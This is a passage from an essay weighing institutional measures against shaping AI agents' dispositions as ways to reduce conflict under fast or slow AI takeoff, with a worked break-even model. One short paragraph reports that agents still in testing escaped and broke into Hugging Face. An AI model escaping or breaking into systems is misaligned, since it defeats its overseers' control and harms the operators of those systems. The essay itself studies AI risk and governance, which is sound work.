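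### Capability and its spread into armies and governments

These forecasts concern what AI can do, but whether people still mediate depends on what they let it do, which may change much more slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to technologies that profoundly changed society, such as electricity and the internet, rather than to an independent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than AI's abilities do. They also doubt that agents can yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their tests.

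Software development gives some support to this view. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need human engineers. People have moved to the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to hand over. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself without human help.

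Armed forces adopt different uses of AI at different times, so a single date of adoption can be misleading. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offers commercial chatbots to about three million staff. Giving people a chatbot takes far less time than giving software authority over weapons, which requires testing, new doctrine and commanders who will take responsibility for the result. Yet an analyst using a chatbot was enough to send American forces towards a Chinese cargo ship. Human mediation can therefore weaken well before any government decides to give it up.

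Slow adoption also offers little protection from agents that escape before anyone has adopted them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and an escape could do more damage as such agents become more capable.

If AI capability rises within months but armies and ministries take years to use it, a government that sees a rival's laboratory pull ahead may expect to lose most future disputes, even though the rival's army hasn't changed yet. In Powell's account, an expected shift in power like this can start a war. People would still decide whether to fight, so crisis channels and monitoring would be useful despite the fast technical takeoff. They could keep governments from overestimating the rival's lead, though they wouldn't remove the temptation to attack early.

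### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how much the choice depends on the probability of a slow takeoff. Its numbers are invented. Suppose institutional work cuts the risk of serious conflict by 10% under slow takeoff and 1% under fast takeoff, while disposition work cuts it by 3% and 5%. If *q* is the probability of a slow takeoff, the average reductions in percent are:

- institutional work: 10*q* + 1(1 − *q*)
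- disposition work: 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*)

They are equal when 7*q* = 4(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 4/11, or about 36%. Institutional work is better if a slow takeoff is more likely than that. If automatic triggers raise the effect of institutional work under fast takeoff from 1% to 3%, the condition becomes 7*q* = 2(1 − *q*), and the threshold falls to 2/9, or about 22%.

| Probability of slow takeoff | Institutional work | Institutional work with automatic triggers | Disposition work |
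|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 4.0% |

Someone who thinks a slow takeoff has a 30% chance should therefore rank institutional work with automatic triggers first, disposition work second, and a hotline that depends on a duty officer third.

The calculation assumes that conflict is equally likely in slow and fast takeoffs. If a fast takeoff doubles the risk, the same percentage reduction in risk prevents twice as much conflict there, and the original threshold rises from 36% to 8/15, or about 53%. Reasonable people could disagree enough about this assumption alone to reverse the choice.

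Cost can also reverse the ranking. If slow and fast takeoff are equally likely, institutional work cuts the risk by 5.5% and disposition work by 4%, but if the institutional programme costs twice as much, disposition work achieves more per dollar. Disposition work is also more neglected. Governments, companies and law firms already employ many people on AI liability, while the Center on Long-Term Risk says that a lack of capacity limits its research. One more researcher would probably make a larger difference in disposition work, provided there is a workable method to develop.

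Diminishing returns favour funding both programmes. Suppose half of a budget achieves 70% of what the whole would. At even odds, a funder who splits the money cuts the risk by about 6.7% (70% of 5.5 plus 70% of 4), more than either programme achieves with the whole budget. This assumes that the two effects add up, which they may not. Shared monitoring could make surrogate goals more believable and so more valuable, but a standard that lets agents prove they can't back down could undo some of the benefit of training them to be flexible.

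The largest omission may be that institutions can change the speed of takeoff. Narayanan suggests that regulators should focus on fully automated AI self-improvement, because people lose their chances to intervene when AI builds its successors without them. Lifland and colleagues, who expect much faster progress, want companies to pause or slow development and governments to follow with an international agreement. If such a rule raised the probability of a slow takeoff from 30% to 50%, and conflict were twice as likely under a fast one, the average risk of conflict would fall by about 12%, more than any figure in the table. But rivals would need to trust each other to comply, so the rule would face the same commitment problem as an arms agreement.

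### Objections to the division of labour

Automatic rules are the clearest exception to the claim, but under fast takeoff agents may outgrow them, as they outgrew the price bands in Wang and Saxena's simulations. If agents' horizons grow tenfold in a year, a threshold that worked against last year's agents may be useless against this year's. An AI system could revise the thresholds as agents change, but then its reliability and who controls it would matter as much as the rule.

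Laws can also get developers to do disposition work they would otherwise skip. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, partly through adversarial testing. Regulators could press for tests of whether a model makes threats, retaliates excessively or recommends commitments it can't undo, but they would first have to establish that conflict between agents counts as a systemic risk. A common requirement would help developers who fear that a less aggressive agent will get worse deals than their competitors' agents. The Act exempts military uses, so the requirement wouldn't cover the systems that matter most in a war.

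Training also takes time and cooperation. Anthropic could adopt inoculation prompting quickly because it controls its own training and benefits from the technique, but it can't retrain OpenAI's or China's models. Measures that both sides must adopt and verify, such as an agreed fallback for clashing demands, start to resemble treaties and take as long to adopt.

A fast takeoff may also weaken the assumption that dispositions persist as AI systems change. Suppose systems design their successors every few weeks, and each redesign has a 90% chance of preserving a trait. The trait then has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten redesigns. Developers could test every generation, but they would have little time and few working tests. Under slow takeoff, they could notice that a trait had been lost and correct it before the next release.

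Agreements that people make during the slow part of a takeoff, however, may still shape how AI systems behave in the fast part, when people no longer mediate. If two governments agree to give each other at least 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, their officials can write that rule into the instructions and training of every agent that later negotiates for them. The agents would then apply the rule even in exchanges that no person follows.

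Bad bargains can persist in the same way, as when a government automates a threat so that nobody can withdraw it. Good bargains can also break down, because a side that grows more powerful may have a reason to delete the old rule from its agents' instructions. Copying a bargain into AI systems makes it quicker to apply, but doesn't give the stronger side a new reason to keep it.

AI could also shorten adoption times if it speeds up negotiations as Finnveden suggests in the essay for Forethought. Drafting and comparing proposals would probably speed up the most, but legislatures would still have to vote and rivals decide whether to trust each other.

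### Acting now or later

Someone who expects a slow takeoff could argue for postponing institutional work. If takeoff lasts years, governments will have time to act, will know more about the agents they are regulating, and will have better AI to help them. A fast takeoff offers no second chance, so people should prepare for it now, mainly through disposition work. On this view, an intervention's value under slow takeoff is a poor reason to work on it today.

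The main argument against waiting is that early defaults become hard to change. Signatures on A2A's Agent Cards are still optional, which suggests this is already happening. Log formats, the fields in a payment mandate and the rules for withdrawing a commitment will probably follow the same pattern. Waiting could make each of these measures harder to adopt, even if takeoff lasts a decade.

Rivals may also find it easier to agree while they don't know who will lead. Suppose two states each see an even chance of having the stronger AI systems in five years. Both might accept a ban on attacks against power grids, since either could end up weaker. Once one is clearly ahead, it has less to gain from the ban.

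Adoption times strengthen the case for starting early, because work on a law that takes 50 months to adopt has to begin 50 months before the law is needed. If AI Futures' forecast is roughly right, such a law started now would come too late for the start of takeoff. It would then make sense to work on measures that one operator or developer can install within months, and on using powers that regulators already have.

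Acting early risks locking in the wrong rule. A trading threshold that is wrong by a factor of two can still be easy to change, but a message format that millions of agents use is not. This suggests settling the formats and the procedures for changing rules early, and leaving the exact thresholds, fines and reporting deadlines until people have seen more incidents.

The same test applies to disposition work. Under a slow takeoff, much of this research could wait for better AI assistants. Clifton and colleagues' exception for irreversible commitments still holds, because no later technical or legal method would help once two such commitments had clashed.
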